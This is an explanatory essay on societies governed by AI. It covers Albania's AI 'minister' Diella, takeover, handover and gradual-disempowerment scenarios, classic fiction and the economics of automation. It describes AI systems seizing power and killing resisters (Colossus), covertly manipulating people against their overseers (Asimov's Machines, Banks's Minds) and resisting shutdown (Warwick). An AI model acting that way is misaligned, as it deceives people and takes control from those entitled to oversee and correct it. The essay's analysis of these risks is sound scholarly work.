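# Societies Governed by AI: The Scenarios and Their Assumptions about Human Obsolescence

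## What it means for AI systems to govern a society

A society governed by AI is one in which AI systems, rather than people, make the decisions that everyone must live by, such as what the rules are, where public money goes, and whom the police may arrest. Novelists described such societies long before anyone could build the machines. Researchers on AI risk have since worked out how one could come about, and the heads of AI companies have discussed the prospect in public since the autumn of 2026. No country is governed this way, but there have been AI "candidates" for office, an AI "minister", and an island whose developer promises rule by an AI council. These cases are useful mostly as examples of what gets called government by AI but fits the description badly.

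### Governing, advising and carrying out orders

Governing means making binding collective decisions (rules, budgets, the use of force) and ensuring that they are carried out. Most of what AI systems do inside governments falls outside that definition. A model that forecasts how many households will apply for housing benefit next year provides advice, which a minister may ignore. A system that checks each application against the rules and pays out the money carries out decisions that people have made. AI would govern here only if a system set the benefit rate or the eligibility rules, and offices paid accordingly without any person having made that choice.

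Carrying out orders is harder to distinguish from governing than the example suggests, because orders never settle everything. An order to "pay households in need" leaves many decisions to whoever makes the payments. Human officials make such decisions every day, and we still say that the minister governs, because the minister can find out what they did and overrule them. Who governs therefore depends on a second distinction, between formal authority and effective control.

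Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision. Effective control is the ability to notice a decision, change or stop it, and have the change take effect. An official can lose any one of these abilities and keep the others. A minister who signs four hundred machine-drafted decisions a day notices very little about them. Another may notice a bad decision but have no staff left who could work out a better one. A third may issue a correction that no office can put into the software.

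Formal authority does not always bring effective control. Every act of the British Parliament still requires the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. AI systems could similarly run a country whose laws never mention them, or hold a legal title that gives them no influence.

### Candidates, a minister and an island

In 2019 TRT World ran a column about three machines in electoral politics. "Alice" had campaigned for the Russian presidency in 2018 as "the president who knows you best" and received, by the column's count, a couple of thousand votes. "Michihito Matsuda" had come third in the mayoral election in Tama, western Tokyo, with a similar number. SAM, from New Zealand, was being prepared for the 2020 general election.

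The column should not take the campaigns' claims at face value. The 2018 Russian ballot listed eight candidates, all human, so no vote for Alice can have counted towards the result. New Zealand accepts only registered electors as candidates, and SAM did not stand. Michihito Matsuda is a man who campaigned under the image of a robot and promised to use AI in the town's decisions. If he had won, he would have held the office and chosen whether to follow the software's recommendations, so the AI would have been his adviser.

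Albania went further, at least in what its government announced. Diella (the name means "sun") began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal for documents and services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society, AKSHI, first built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a "minister". He said it would take all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts, and that these would become "100 per cent corruption-free", as Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* reported at the time. If Diella had taken these decisions, it would have been governing in this one area, because a tender award commits public money and binds the losers as well as the winner.

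DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found, however, that the decree appointing the cabinet did not list a minister called Diella. Rama himself received responsibility for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and the constitution requires members of the Council of Ministers to be natural persons, that is, human beings.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees before the Constitutional Court. The court rejected the challenge on procedural grounds on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The disputed provisions addressed one person, the prime minister, and so laid down no general rule that the court could review, and the members had no standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers. The majority still described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality (it can hold no rights or duties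 in law), cannot act independently, and serves to process tender data faster. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), an Albanian news report on the reasoning, quotes the court as holding that using a technological tool cannot "create, extend, transfer or replace" a public power. Responsibility stays with the official to whom the law gives the decision. The judges also want human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

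One judge agreed with the outcome but objected that the majority had gone beyond what the applicants asked. Two others dissented. They thought the court should have decided the merits, because a minister has to be a physical person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that calling software a minister was more than a matter of image.

So Diella has no formal authority. It is harder to tell whether it has taken over any effective control, because the government has published so little. In October 2025 DW found that the avatar gave users simple answers. It found no evidence that Diella had a role in decisions, and no official information about its training data, code or human supervision. According to the Council of Ministers' website, as reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, Diella had 972,000 interactions up to September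 2025, and 36,000 documents bear its digital seal. The website describes its mission as providing accessible services and digital documents and bringing more AI into important sectors, and does not mention awarding contracts.

The plans Rama presented in November 2026 again concern tenders, but they promise less. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that under a new centralised system, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a file on each business so that bidders no longer have to collect papers. A second system, Gjoni, is to handle a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama as saying that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process will not stay closed off on Diella's screen, and anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand.

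That concession matters more than the title of minister. An official who receives a finished risk analysis and finished documents, without the time or means to redo them, keeps the legal power that the court insists on but may decide nothing. A losing bidder who goes through the file page by page can notice mistakes, and the power to suspend the system allows it to be stopped. Albania could formally satisfy its Constitutional Court and still fail to notice mistakes or stop the system.

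Sensay Island, in the Philippines, reverses this arrangement. Dan Thomson, a British entrepreneur whose chatbot company is also called Sensay, plans a cabinet of 17 AI replicas of historical figures, including Marcus Aurelius, Eleanor Roosevelt and Nelson Mandela. His company would train each replica on the person's writings and speeches, and the replicas would debate and vote on the island's affairs. Nine elected human residents could veto or halt the cabinet's decisions. Metropol's *Létrejött a világ első mesterséges intelligencia irányította országa* reports that more than 12,000 people have registered as "e-citizens" and that one person lives on the island, but it doesn't explain where the nine residents would come from.

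On paper, the machines would have formal authority and people would keep effective control, as long as the nine who hold the veto pay attention and somebody obeys it. But even the formal authority is limited. Thomson claims to hold the lease and the development rights, which would make Sensay's constitution something like the house rules of a resort, and the island remains subject to Philippine law.

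### Four routes to AI rule

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as software, the web or other agents. A program that finds suppliers, writes to them and places the order is an agent, but one that only answers a question about tender law is not. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

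In a takeover, AI systems gain governing power against the will of the people who hold it. Takeover scenarios assume that alignment has failed, since the systems act against the people they were supposed to serve. These scenarios usually also assume that the systems are superintelligent, or at least have a decisive advantage in some field such as hacking or weapons, because the people in charge have armies and would probably fight.

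In a handover, people deliberately give governing power to AI systems. Rama proposed a small handover in his first promise about tenders. He wanted honesty, while others might hope for competence, speed or an end to party quarrels. People must believe that a system is aligned before they hand over power to it, but that belief may be wrong. In 2026, people began to dispute publicly whether a handover would ever be wise, even to a system that really did serve people well.

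In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements, without a seizure of power or a single moment of decision. A bank replaces its loan officers with AI, a ministry replaces its caseworkers, and a newspaper replaces most of its editors, each for reasons that make sense to the people involved. The worry is that institutions that no longer need people will eventually stop serving them. For this to happen, AI only has to do the work cheaply and well enough, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence.

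On the remaining route, a few people rule through AI. A president, a general staff or the owners of a company use AI systems to do work that once took thousands of officials, soldiers and police officers, any of whom might have refused an order. The systems are aligned in the narrow sense that they do what their controllers want, and the danger comes from the controllers.

This is human rule, because some person can still notice a decision, reverse it and see the reversal take effect. The governed may be unable to tell, because they receive the same automated permit refusal and meet the same drone at the roadblock whether a dictator or a machine is in charge. Albania offers a mild example. After Diella said in a video speech to parliament that the real danger to constitutions had always come from "the inhumane decisions of those in power", Dawn noted that nobody could say who or what had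 written the speech. People who configure a system can also steer decisions that appear to be the machine's. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The accusation is against people, not the software, but it concerns the agency that Diella would have relied on when awarding tenders.

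Whether a society is ruled by AI systems or by a dictator who uses them affects what people could do about it. A dictator is an identifiable person who grows old, can lose the support of allies and can stand trial. People who mistake a dictatorship for machine rule will look for a fault in the software. If AI systems do rule and people mistake a figurehead for the ruler, deposing the figurehead will not change the decisions.

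One route can also lead to another. Rulers who govern through AI for long enough may lose the ability to check or correct it, and the AI then governs even though they remain in office. If people hand extensive powers to AI systems, a later takeover would be easy or unnecessary.

### What the scenarios assume

Scenarios of AI rule lean on five factual assumptions, in different combinations.

- Redundancy: AI does nearly all work at least as well as people and more cheaply, so that neither production nor the running of institutions requires human labour.
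- Irreversible dependence: people who have delegated decisions to AI cannot take them back, because the skills, the staff or the alternatives have gone.
- Lost leverage: institutions stop serving people they do not need. Leverage is the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, military service or consent.
- Joint action: many AI systems, which rival companies built for different purposes, behave as one ruler.
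- Acquiescence: people let it happen, whether they approve, fail to notice or cannot agree on how to stop it.

Writers often use the phrase "human obsolescence" to mean several things at once. It can mean that people are no longer needed for production, for running institutions, or for keeping rulers in power, and any one of these can easily be true without the others. A pensioner may produce nothing for the market and run no office, but a government that wants to win the next election still needs her vote. None of the three meanings implies that people lack worth.

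Each route requires its own selection from the list.

| Route | Redundancy | Irreversible dependence | Lost leverage | Joint action | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Not needed | Not needed; force can do the same work | Not needed, though leverage helps resistance | Needed, unless one system is strong enough alone | Not needed; resistance only has to fail |
| Handover | Not needed | Only if it is to be permanent | Not needed | Only if power goes to many systems at once | Needed from those who hold power |
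| Gradual disempowerment | Needed in most roles that give people influence | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed, in the sense that nobody halts it in time |
| Rule by a few through AI | Only for soldiers, police and officials | Not needed | Needed for the many, not for the few | Not needed; the systems only have to obey | Needed from the many, unless force replaces it |

The scenario in the takeover row does not depend on humans being obsolete, although stories about machine conquest often begin with machines that no longer need us. Conquerors regularly need the people they conquer. The East India Company, for example, governed much of India with Indian soldiers, clerks and taxes. An AI system that seized power while it still needed people to mine ore and repair power lines would likewise have a reason to keep them alive and working. Evidence that human work will remain valuable is therefore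 not evidence against a takeover itself, but it does bear on how a takeover would turn out and how long it would last, because people who are needed have something to bargain with.

A handover does not require people to be powerless. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. The government acted from a position of strength, because it expected better decisions, and Parliament can take the power back by passing a law. People at the height of their influence could likewise hand decisions to AI. As long as they could reverse the arrangement, they would keep effective control, and it would be closer to delegation than to AI rule. Whether it stays that way depends on whether the dependence assumption holds.

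Gradual disempowerment requires the most assumptions of any scenario, since four of the five must hold at once. If people kept some leverage, or could take back control of decisions without unacceptable losses, the process would stall short of AI rule. But it does not require a malicious actor or AI systems to conspire, so showing that AI systems would fail to coordinate does not help rule it out.

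Evidence about the five assumptions cannot settle whether AI rule would be good. Someone could accept all five and welcome AI rule, or think it very unlikely and still find it abhorrent. The Albanian debate also shows that people object to it for different kinds of reasons. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that algorithms "cannot weigh moral consequences", which is a claim about what machines can do that a better machine might refute. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported that Rama, before the UN General Assembly in September 2026, raised an objection that would apply even to a machine that governed flawlessly: no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and behind every decision affecting the public there must be a legal mandate, a human institution and a name that can answer for it.

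## Machine-governed societies in fiction and what they assume

Eight fictional accounts of machine rule, the earliest from 1863, differ mainly in how the machines gain power and whether people could take it back.

### Machines that people cannot do without

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler, who signed it "Cellarius", argues that people are building the creature that will succeed them as ruler of the earth. He says machines descend from earlier machines much as animals descend from earlier animals, except that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Because each improvement suits somebody, people keep making machines more powerful and better able to regulate themselves, until humans become the inferior race.

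Butler expects machine rule to be kind. Man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and the machines will look after him because they need him to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. People in this future lose their supremacy and have no say in how things are run, but they remain indispensable. The letter ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. Butler adds that anyone who calls this impossible has admitted that the servitude has already begun. It is unclear how seriously he meant any of this, since the same letter admires the pocket watch as a "beautiful" little animal.

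In a preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler recalls that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, a whole country takes the letter's advice. A professor's treatise persuades the Erewhonians to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The professor estimates that people stripped of all tools, and of the knowledge to make new ones, would die out within six weeks, but the Erewhonians survive because they can choose how far back to go. A rival author in the novel replies that machines are only limbs outside the body, so a spade extends a man's arm rather than ruling him.

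In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate cells, where the Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation by screen at the press of a button. They spend their days giving and hearing lectures. A Central Committee still announces changes, but it no longer causes them and yields to pressure whose origin nobody knows. Each technician understands one part of the Machine, and nobody understands all of it. When the music is interrupted by gasping noises and the bathwater begins to smell, people complain, are reassured and grow used to it. Then the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down, nobody can mend it, and the civilisation dies.

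Strictly speaking, nobody governs in Forster's story. There is no sign that the Machine wants anything, and the committee only appears to decide. People gave up effective control, and no one else gained it. The plot depends on deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Forster could choose how far it had gone, but researchers can now study it in experiments.

### Servants who take charge

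In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines have a good purpose. An inventor named Sledge, horrified by a war that his own work made possible, builds humanoid robots whose Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in a small American town offering free service, and people sign over their property in return. Soon the robots forbid driving, carpentry and most sports because somebody might get hurt. Anyone who remains unhappy receives drugs or brain surgery. People are left with nothing to do. They cannot take power back, because a single brain on a distant planet controls every robot and has shielded itself against Sledge's weapon.

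Williamson's story is a counterexample to the belief that a machine is safe if it sincerely tries to protect us. Sledge's robots do exactly what their directive requires, but he wrote it to prevent harm and left out freedom. The story's weak point is that Williamson needs the robots to do every job better than people do but doesn't explain how they became able to.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, machines manage the world's economy, but people keep their jobs, their offices and apparently their freedom. Four supercomputers, called the Machines, are each responsible for one of the Earth's four Regions (Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern) and calculate what each industry should produce, and where. The Machines obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. People follow the Machines'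 directions because doing so works. A human World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, sits above four human deputies. One deputy cheerfully calls his own job a sinecure, and another insists that his Region could manage without its Machine, though more slowly.

Byerley worries about small failures: World Steel has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almadén are falling behind, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid off workers. In the Eastern Region, waste is still below a tenth of one per cent of turnover, but in the Machine's first years it was nearer a thousandth of one per cent. Such errors should not happen, so Byerley works through the possible causes.

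Byerley first asks whether a Machine could be faulty. The director of research says it could not, and adds that no human being could check. Mathematicians designed a computer, which helped design a more complicated one, and the Machines are the result of ten such steps. Asked to explain the error over steel, a Machine replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." It also seems that no one could have fed in false data, because the Machines reject any figure that conflicts with the rest of their data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. The remaining possibility is that people are disobeying the Machines. Byerley discovers that people behind several of the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring instructions to discredit the system, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

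Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that this cannot be the explanation and that the ban will not work. Whenever an executive departs from his instructions, the Machine adds the departure to its data, so it can predict how far he will stray and correct for it in advance. If the best output is 100 tons and a manager always makes a tenth less than he is told, the Machine tells him to make 111 and he produces about 100. Calvin reasons that if disobedience cannot cause errors, the errors must be deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the most likely cause of disruption is the destruction of the Machines. They are therefore easing their opponents out of influential posts while hurting them as little as possible. A factory owner loses his plant and finds a lesser job in the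 one that replaced it, and an engineer loses charge of the canal.

If Calvin is right, Byerley still has formal authority but no effective control. He barely notices the Machines' decisions, because each deputy has an innocent local explanation for what went wrong, and he cannot work out better decisions himself. If he issues an order against the Machines, they will adjust for it as they do for a stubborn manager.

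But he also cannot be sure that Calvin is right. She calls her account of the Machines' corrections a guess based on a lifetime's experience. Members of the Society would do equally badly whether they had disobeyed good instructions or the Machines had given them bad ones. Villafranca, the canal engineer, swore that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. A stored copy of that first answer would show whether he was lying and could separate the two theories, but nobody in the story looks for one. Asimov's puzzle about who governs therefore rests partly on poor record-keeping, not only on people's inability to understand the Machines.

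In the last pages, Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood had always decided that future. As Deseret News (2026) recounts in a retrospective on Asimov, she finds it wonderful that "only the Machines, from now on, are inevitable", while Byerley finds it horrible, and the reader has to choose. More facts would not settle the disagreement, because someone could accept everything Calvin believes about the Machines and still agree with Byerley if they value having a say regardless of how well things turn out.

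### Seizure and comfortable consent

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a computer rules humanity openly. The American president gives it sole command of the nuclear arsenal so that no enemy can exploit human hesitation, and its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it off to prevent interference. Colossus then finds a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two demand a connection. When the governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until it is restored. They merge and offer humanity a choice between peace under their rule and death. Forbin's side secretly tries to regain control, but Colossus discovers the attempts and kills those responsible.

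The president gives Colossus control only of the missiles, and Colossus uses it to gain every other power. He deliberately makes the handover irreversible, because a deterrent that somebody can switch off is less frightening. Human labour is still useful to Colossus, which orders people to build it a more powerful successor, but it does not need to bargain with them because it can destroy their cities.

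In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published from 1987 to 2012, people know that machines run their society and are mostly content with that. The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds operate its ships and artificial worlds, and they produce more than anyone could want. The Culture grew out of an alliance of spacefaring peoples and their machines rather than through conquest. People play games, travel, study and throw parties, and some work for the Culture's diplomatic service because they enjoy it.

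They also keep some real power. The population votes on large questions, including whether to go to war with the Idiran empire, and part of it broke away rather than fight. It is less clear whether they could take over the Minds' everyday decisions, because hardly anyone tries. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's covert service has a machine blackmail a champion player into entering a contest in a foreign empire, and hides from him what the contest is meant to achieve. The result is arguably good for the empire's subjects. But if the Minds can manipulate one of the Culture's cleverest citizens so easily, the others cannot know how much of their contentment comes from their own choices.

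### Owners and engineers behind the machines

Kurt Vonnegut got the idea for *Player Piano* (1952) from a computer-operated milling machine he saw while working for General Electric. In the novel, engineers automated America's factories while most people were away fighting a third world war, and the soldiers came home to find their work gone. Managers and engineers now run the country with a giant computer, EPICAC, which calculates how much of everything the economy should make. Test scores on punched cards determine who may become a manager or engineer. Most others choose between the army and a public works corps. They have decent houses and full refrigerators, but no say in how the country is run and very little to do.

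The people in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* could take power back, or at least they still have the practical skills to try. Rebels seize the town of Ilium, and the crowd smashes useful and useless machines alike. The army surrounds the town, but people begin repairing the machines for pleasure before the leaders surrender. Vonnegut shows people who have kept their skills but depend on machines out of habit and enjoyment.

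Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) begins with a management program in a fast-food restaurant in Cary, North Carolina. It directs the minimum-wage staff through headsets, one small task at a time. The software spreads through the service industry, robots with good vision follow, and most Americans lose their jobs. They end up in cheap government housing, with food provided and contraceptives in the water. The narrator escapes only because his father had bought shares in a project in Australia, where every resident has a claim on what the robots produce.

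People make the decisions in both halves of *Manna*. In America, they are the few who own the machines, and they appear to be waiting for the poor to die out. In Australia, the residents take part in governing, most of them with AI implants. Marshall Brain attributes the difference to ownership. The comparison is tidy because he chose how the two countries differ and what happens in each.

### Which assumptions the plots need

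A plot needs an assumption if the story would not make sense without it. Some works show how the assumption comes true, while others only state that it does.

| Work | Redundancy | Irreversible dependence | Lost leverage | Joint action | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 letter and *Erewhon* | Not needed; the machines rely on people | Needed in the letter, reversed in the novel | Not needed; people keep some | Asserted; machines act as one race | Needed; each improvement suits somebody |
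| Forster, "The Machine Stops" | Needed, mostly asserted | Needed, and shown | Not needed | Built in; there is one Machine | Needed, and shown |
| Williamson, "With Folded Hands" | Needed, asserted | Needed; the robots enforce it | Contradicted; useless people receive endless care | Built in; one brain runs every robot | Needed at first, then surgery replaces it |
| Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" | Not needed; the Tropics lack workers | Needed, on two experts' word | Not needed | Needed; the Machines share a law and data | Needed; secrecy helps |
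| Vonnegut, *Player Piano* | Needed, and shown | Not needed; skills survive | Needed for political influence only | Not needed | Needed, and shown |
| Jones, *Colossus* | Not needed | Needed; engineers designed it in | Not needed; threats suffice | Needed for world rule, asserted | Needed for the first handover only |
| Banks, Culture novels | Asserted; a life of leisure rests on it | Left open | Contradicted; the Minds are generous | Asserted; the Minds broadly agree | Needed, as consent |
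| Brain, *Manna* (America) | Needed, and shown in stages | Not needed; the owners keep control | Needed, and shown | Not needed | Needed from the poor, mostly asserted |

Acquiescence appears in every row, even if only at the start. Lost leverage, on which gradual disempowerment depends, is much rarer. Only *Manna* takes it to the point where people whom nobody needs face slow elimination. Vonnegut's government keeps its surplus citizens comfortable, and Williamson and Banks imagine machines that take generous care of people who can do nothing for them in return. A novelist can simply give the machines a reason to care, such as Williamson's Prime Directive or the good character of Banks's Minds, but a real institution would need some other reason to look after people.

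The stories argue least for the assumption that machines would act together. Forster and Williamson avoid the problem by having only one machine. Asimov at least offers a mechanism, since his four Machines obey the same law and use each other's results as data, so they can arrive at the same policy without conspiring. In *Colossus*, two systems that rival powers built to threaten each other discover almost immediately that they share a goal, and the whole plot depends on this.

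### A forecast from the same premise

Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way *Erewhon* describes. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, also predicted this in his 1997 book *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*.

Warwick argues that companies automate because it is profitable, and that armies that fear each other give their robotic weapons more and more autonomy, which no country can easily stop doing while its rivals continue. He also expects machines to become more intelligent than people, since engineers can enlarge a computer almost without limit, and says machines can spread into space where people cannot follow. Even if machines do not seek power at first, any that modify themselves in ways that strengthen a "will to survive" will be more likely to resist being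 switched off. Warwick concludes that a machine takeover is all but inevitable and that humans will become "merely an insignificant historical dot".

Unlike a novel, Warwick's argument has separate steps that a critic can attack. The economic step explains why people would use machines widely, but a company that automates its warehouse still decides what the warehouse does. The arms race supports Warwick's conclusion better, because it gives commanders a reason to remove the human decision when it slows them down. The survival step is the weakest. Butler noticed in 1863 that people select machines for usefulness, and a machine that resists being switched off is a poor product. The argument therefore requires machines that change themselves faster than their owners can discard the disobedient ones.

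Reviewers found other faults. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, objected to Warwick's habit of attributing motives to computers, as when he suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. The physiologists V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva argued that machines are man-made human organs, as the rival author does in *Erewhon*. They also argued that people could use other machines against any that rebelled. This second objection depends on the machines not acting together, a question Warwick leaves unexamined when he calls robots a "race".

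According to the publisher's blurb, robots already had the brain power of insects, would match cats within five years, and would surpass people in ten to fifty. No robot of 2002 could do what a cat does, but the period predicted for surpassing people, 2007 to 2047, has not ended. The failed prediction about cats weakens Warwick's timing more than his argument from incentives, which never depended on those dates.

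### What a story can be evidence for

Even a story about unlikely events can show that an idea is coherent. In "The Evitable Conflict", Asimov describes a society whose officials hold every office and face no threats, yet are not the ones in power. One coherent exception like this is enough to refute the claim that such officials must be in power. Such stories can also make a conflict of values vivid enough to argue about, as the quarrel between Calvin and Byerley does.

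The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake of drawing conclusions about the world from invented events "generalization from fictional evidence". LessWrong's article of the same name traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argues that even a conscientious novelist has to choose a single course of events. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 20, or say "I don't know", but a novelist has to decide which weapon a character is holding. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a plot contains ten independent details, each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all ten occur is about a third.

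Yudkowsky measures the problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose it takes 100 bits to single out a future as specific as that of *The Matrix*, in which AIs keep people in capsules. Four possibilities would remain after 98 bits, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to narrow the field to a few candidates. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has skipped that step, and is treating one possibility among an astronomical number as a serious candidate because a film depicted it.

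Yudkowsky thinks *The Terminator* distorts debate about AI even when nobody believes the film. People treat it like a historical case from another planet, so they ask who would win a war between humans and robots and overlook the many different kinds of mind that "an AI" could be. He admits to a similar mistake. When somebody cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

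The philosopher Huw Price defends this kind of imagination as a way to grasp the breadth of possible futures, but Yudkowsky's most serious complaint is that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imagination. The effect of these stories depends largely on how many a person knows. Somebody who has read only *Colossus* will look for a seizure of power, while *Manna* and the Culture novels at least suggest other things to look for.

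A wider choice of books does not remove every distortion, because all of them have to work as stories. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an ending may be more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but it would be dull to watch. A slow loss of control would be dull too, so writers include a character who understands what is happening. Butler's Cellarius foresees it, Calvin explains it to Byerley, and in Forster's story a young man named Kuno tells his mother that the Machine is stopping. Readers need such a character to follow the plot, but a real society could lose control of its decisions with nobody able to point it out.

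## Whether AI makes human work redundant

Arguments about AI and jobs often combine three claims: AI can do every task that people do, it does those tasks more cheaply, and people will therefore earn too little to live on. The redundancy assumption includes the first two claims but not the third. The second and third claims each need a further premise to follow from the one before.

A machine that can do a job may still cost too much to use. If a robot cleans hotel rooms as well as a human cleaner but rents for $60 an hour, while the cleaner earns $18, the hotel will keep the cleaner. Getting from "AI can do it" to "AI does it more cheaply" requires a premise about costs, which include hardware and electricity but also rearranging the workplace, checking the machine's work and paying for its mistakes.

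Whether the machine is cheaper also depends on the wage. If the robot's rent falls to $10, it undercuts a cleaner who earns $18 but not one who accepts $9. Cheap machines may therefore push wages down rather than people out of work. Whether the cleaner can live on $9 depends on what food and housing cost by then, and on whether she has other income.

Forecasts often cover only whether AI could do human work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Even if that forecast is right, it leaves open what such AI would cost, what office workers would then earn, and who would do manual work such as plumbing.

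### Why a slower worker can still find work

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to expect that people would find work alongside machines that are better at everything. Under this principle, total output is largest when each producer specialises in whatever it gives up least to make. David Ricardo illustrated it in 1817 with English cloth and Portuguese wine.

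Suppose an hour of machine time yields 20 reports or 10 meals, and an hour of human time yields 1 report or 2 meals. The machine is 20 times as fast at writing and 5 times as fast at cooking. But in the time it takes to cook one meal, a machine could write two reports, while a person could write only half a report. If people spend ten hours cooking instead of writing, they make 20 more meals and write 10 fewer reports. Machines can then cook 20 fewer meals and use the two hours saved to write 40 more reports. The total number of meals stays the same, and there are 30 more reports.

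The same numbers limit what people can earn. A machine needs 0.2 hours to cook the two meals that a person cooks in an hour, so no employer will pay a cook more per hour than it costs to rent a machine for 0.2 hours. The wage won't fall below the rent for 0.05 machine-hours, because a cook could earn that much by writing one report an hour instead.

| Rent of a machine-hour | Cost of a machine-made meal | Highest possible hourly wage |
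|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $20 |
| $10 | $1 | $2 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

Comparative advantage thus guarantees people work at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. The scarcer machines are, the higher the wage can be. While there are too few machines to write all the reports people want, their owners can charge a high rent, and using one to cook would be wasteful. If factories can make more machines cheaply, competition pushes the rent down towards the cost of building and powering one, and the highest possible wage falls with it.

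A falling dollar wage does not necessarily mean poverty. At the highest possible wage, an hour's work buys two meals in every row of the table, because the machines have made meals cheaper too. The cooks become poorer only in things that machines do not make cheaper, such as a flat in the middle of a city. A flat that costs $800 a month takes 40 hours of work at $20 an hour, 400 hours at $2 and 4,000 hours at 20 cents, which is more than the roughly 730 hours in a month.

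People aren't guaranteed even work if they need space or equipment that a machine could use better. Suppose a kitchen rents for $5 an hour and a machine for $10. If the machine cooks ten meals an hour, each meal costs $1.50. A person who cooks two meals an hour produces $3 worth of food, so an employer who rents the kitchen would lose $2 an hour even if the cook worked for nothing. Similarly, horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but farmers had a better use for the land that fed them. A minimum wage can also eliminate a job if it is higher than the most an employer would pay.

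### What the models of full automation assume

Economists have formally modeled an economy in which machines can do everything. Their predictions about wages differ largely because they make different assumptions about what stays scarce.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into small tasks of differing complexity and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. In its model, automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from people, while the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings, raises wages by making the tasks that only people can do more valuable. If there are enough tasks of ever greater complexity, people always have work and their wages may rise forever. If the tasks people can perform have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can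 also fall earlier, when automation outpaces the accumulation of capital and too many workers compete for the remaining tasks.

The optimistic case assumes an endless supply of work for humans, so that full automation always stays some way off. That assumption is hard to maintain once AGI exists, because AGI can by definition do every task that people can. Korinek and Suh also note that automating research could raise productivity enough to benefit both workers and owners, but that resources nobody can reproduce may hold back growth and make the fall in wages worse.

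*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a final stage in which machines are perfect substitutes for labour in both mental and physical work. The Industrial Revolution made labour the bottleneck of the economy, and average returns to labour grew to about 20 times what people need for subsistence. Korinek sees no reason why labour should remain the bottleneck after AGI, and he expects its value to fall as machines accumulate. This requires some other input, such as land or energy, to grow more slowly than the number of machines. Otherwise each new machine would add as much output as the last, and a worker who could do a fifth of a machine's job would still add a fifth as much, however many machines there were.

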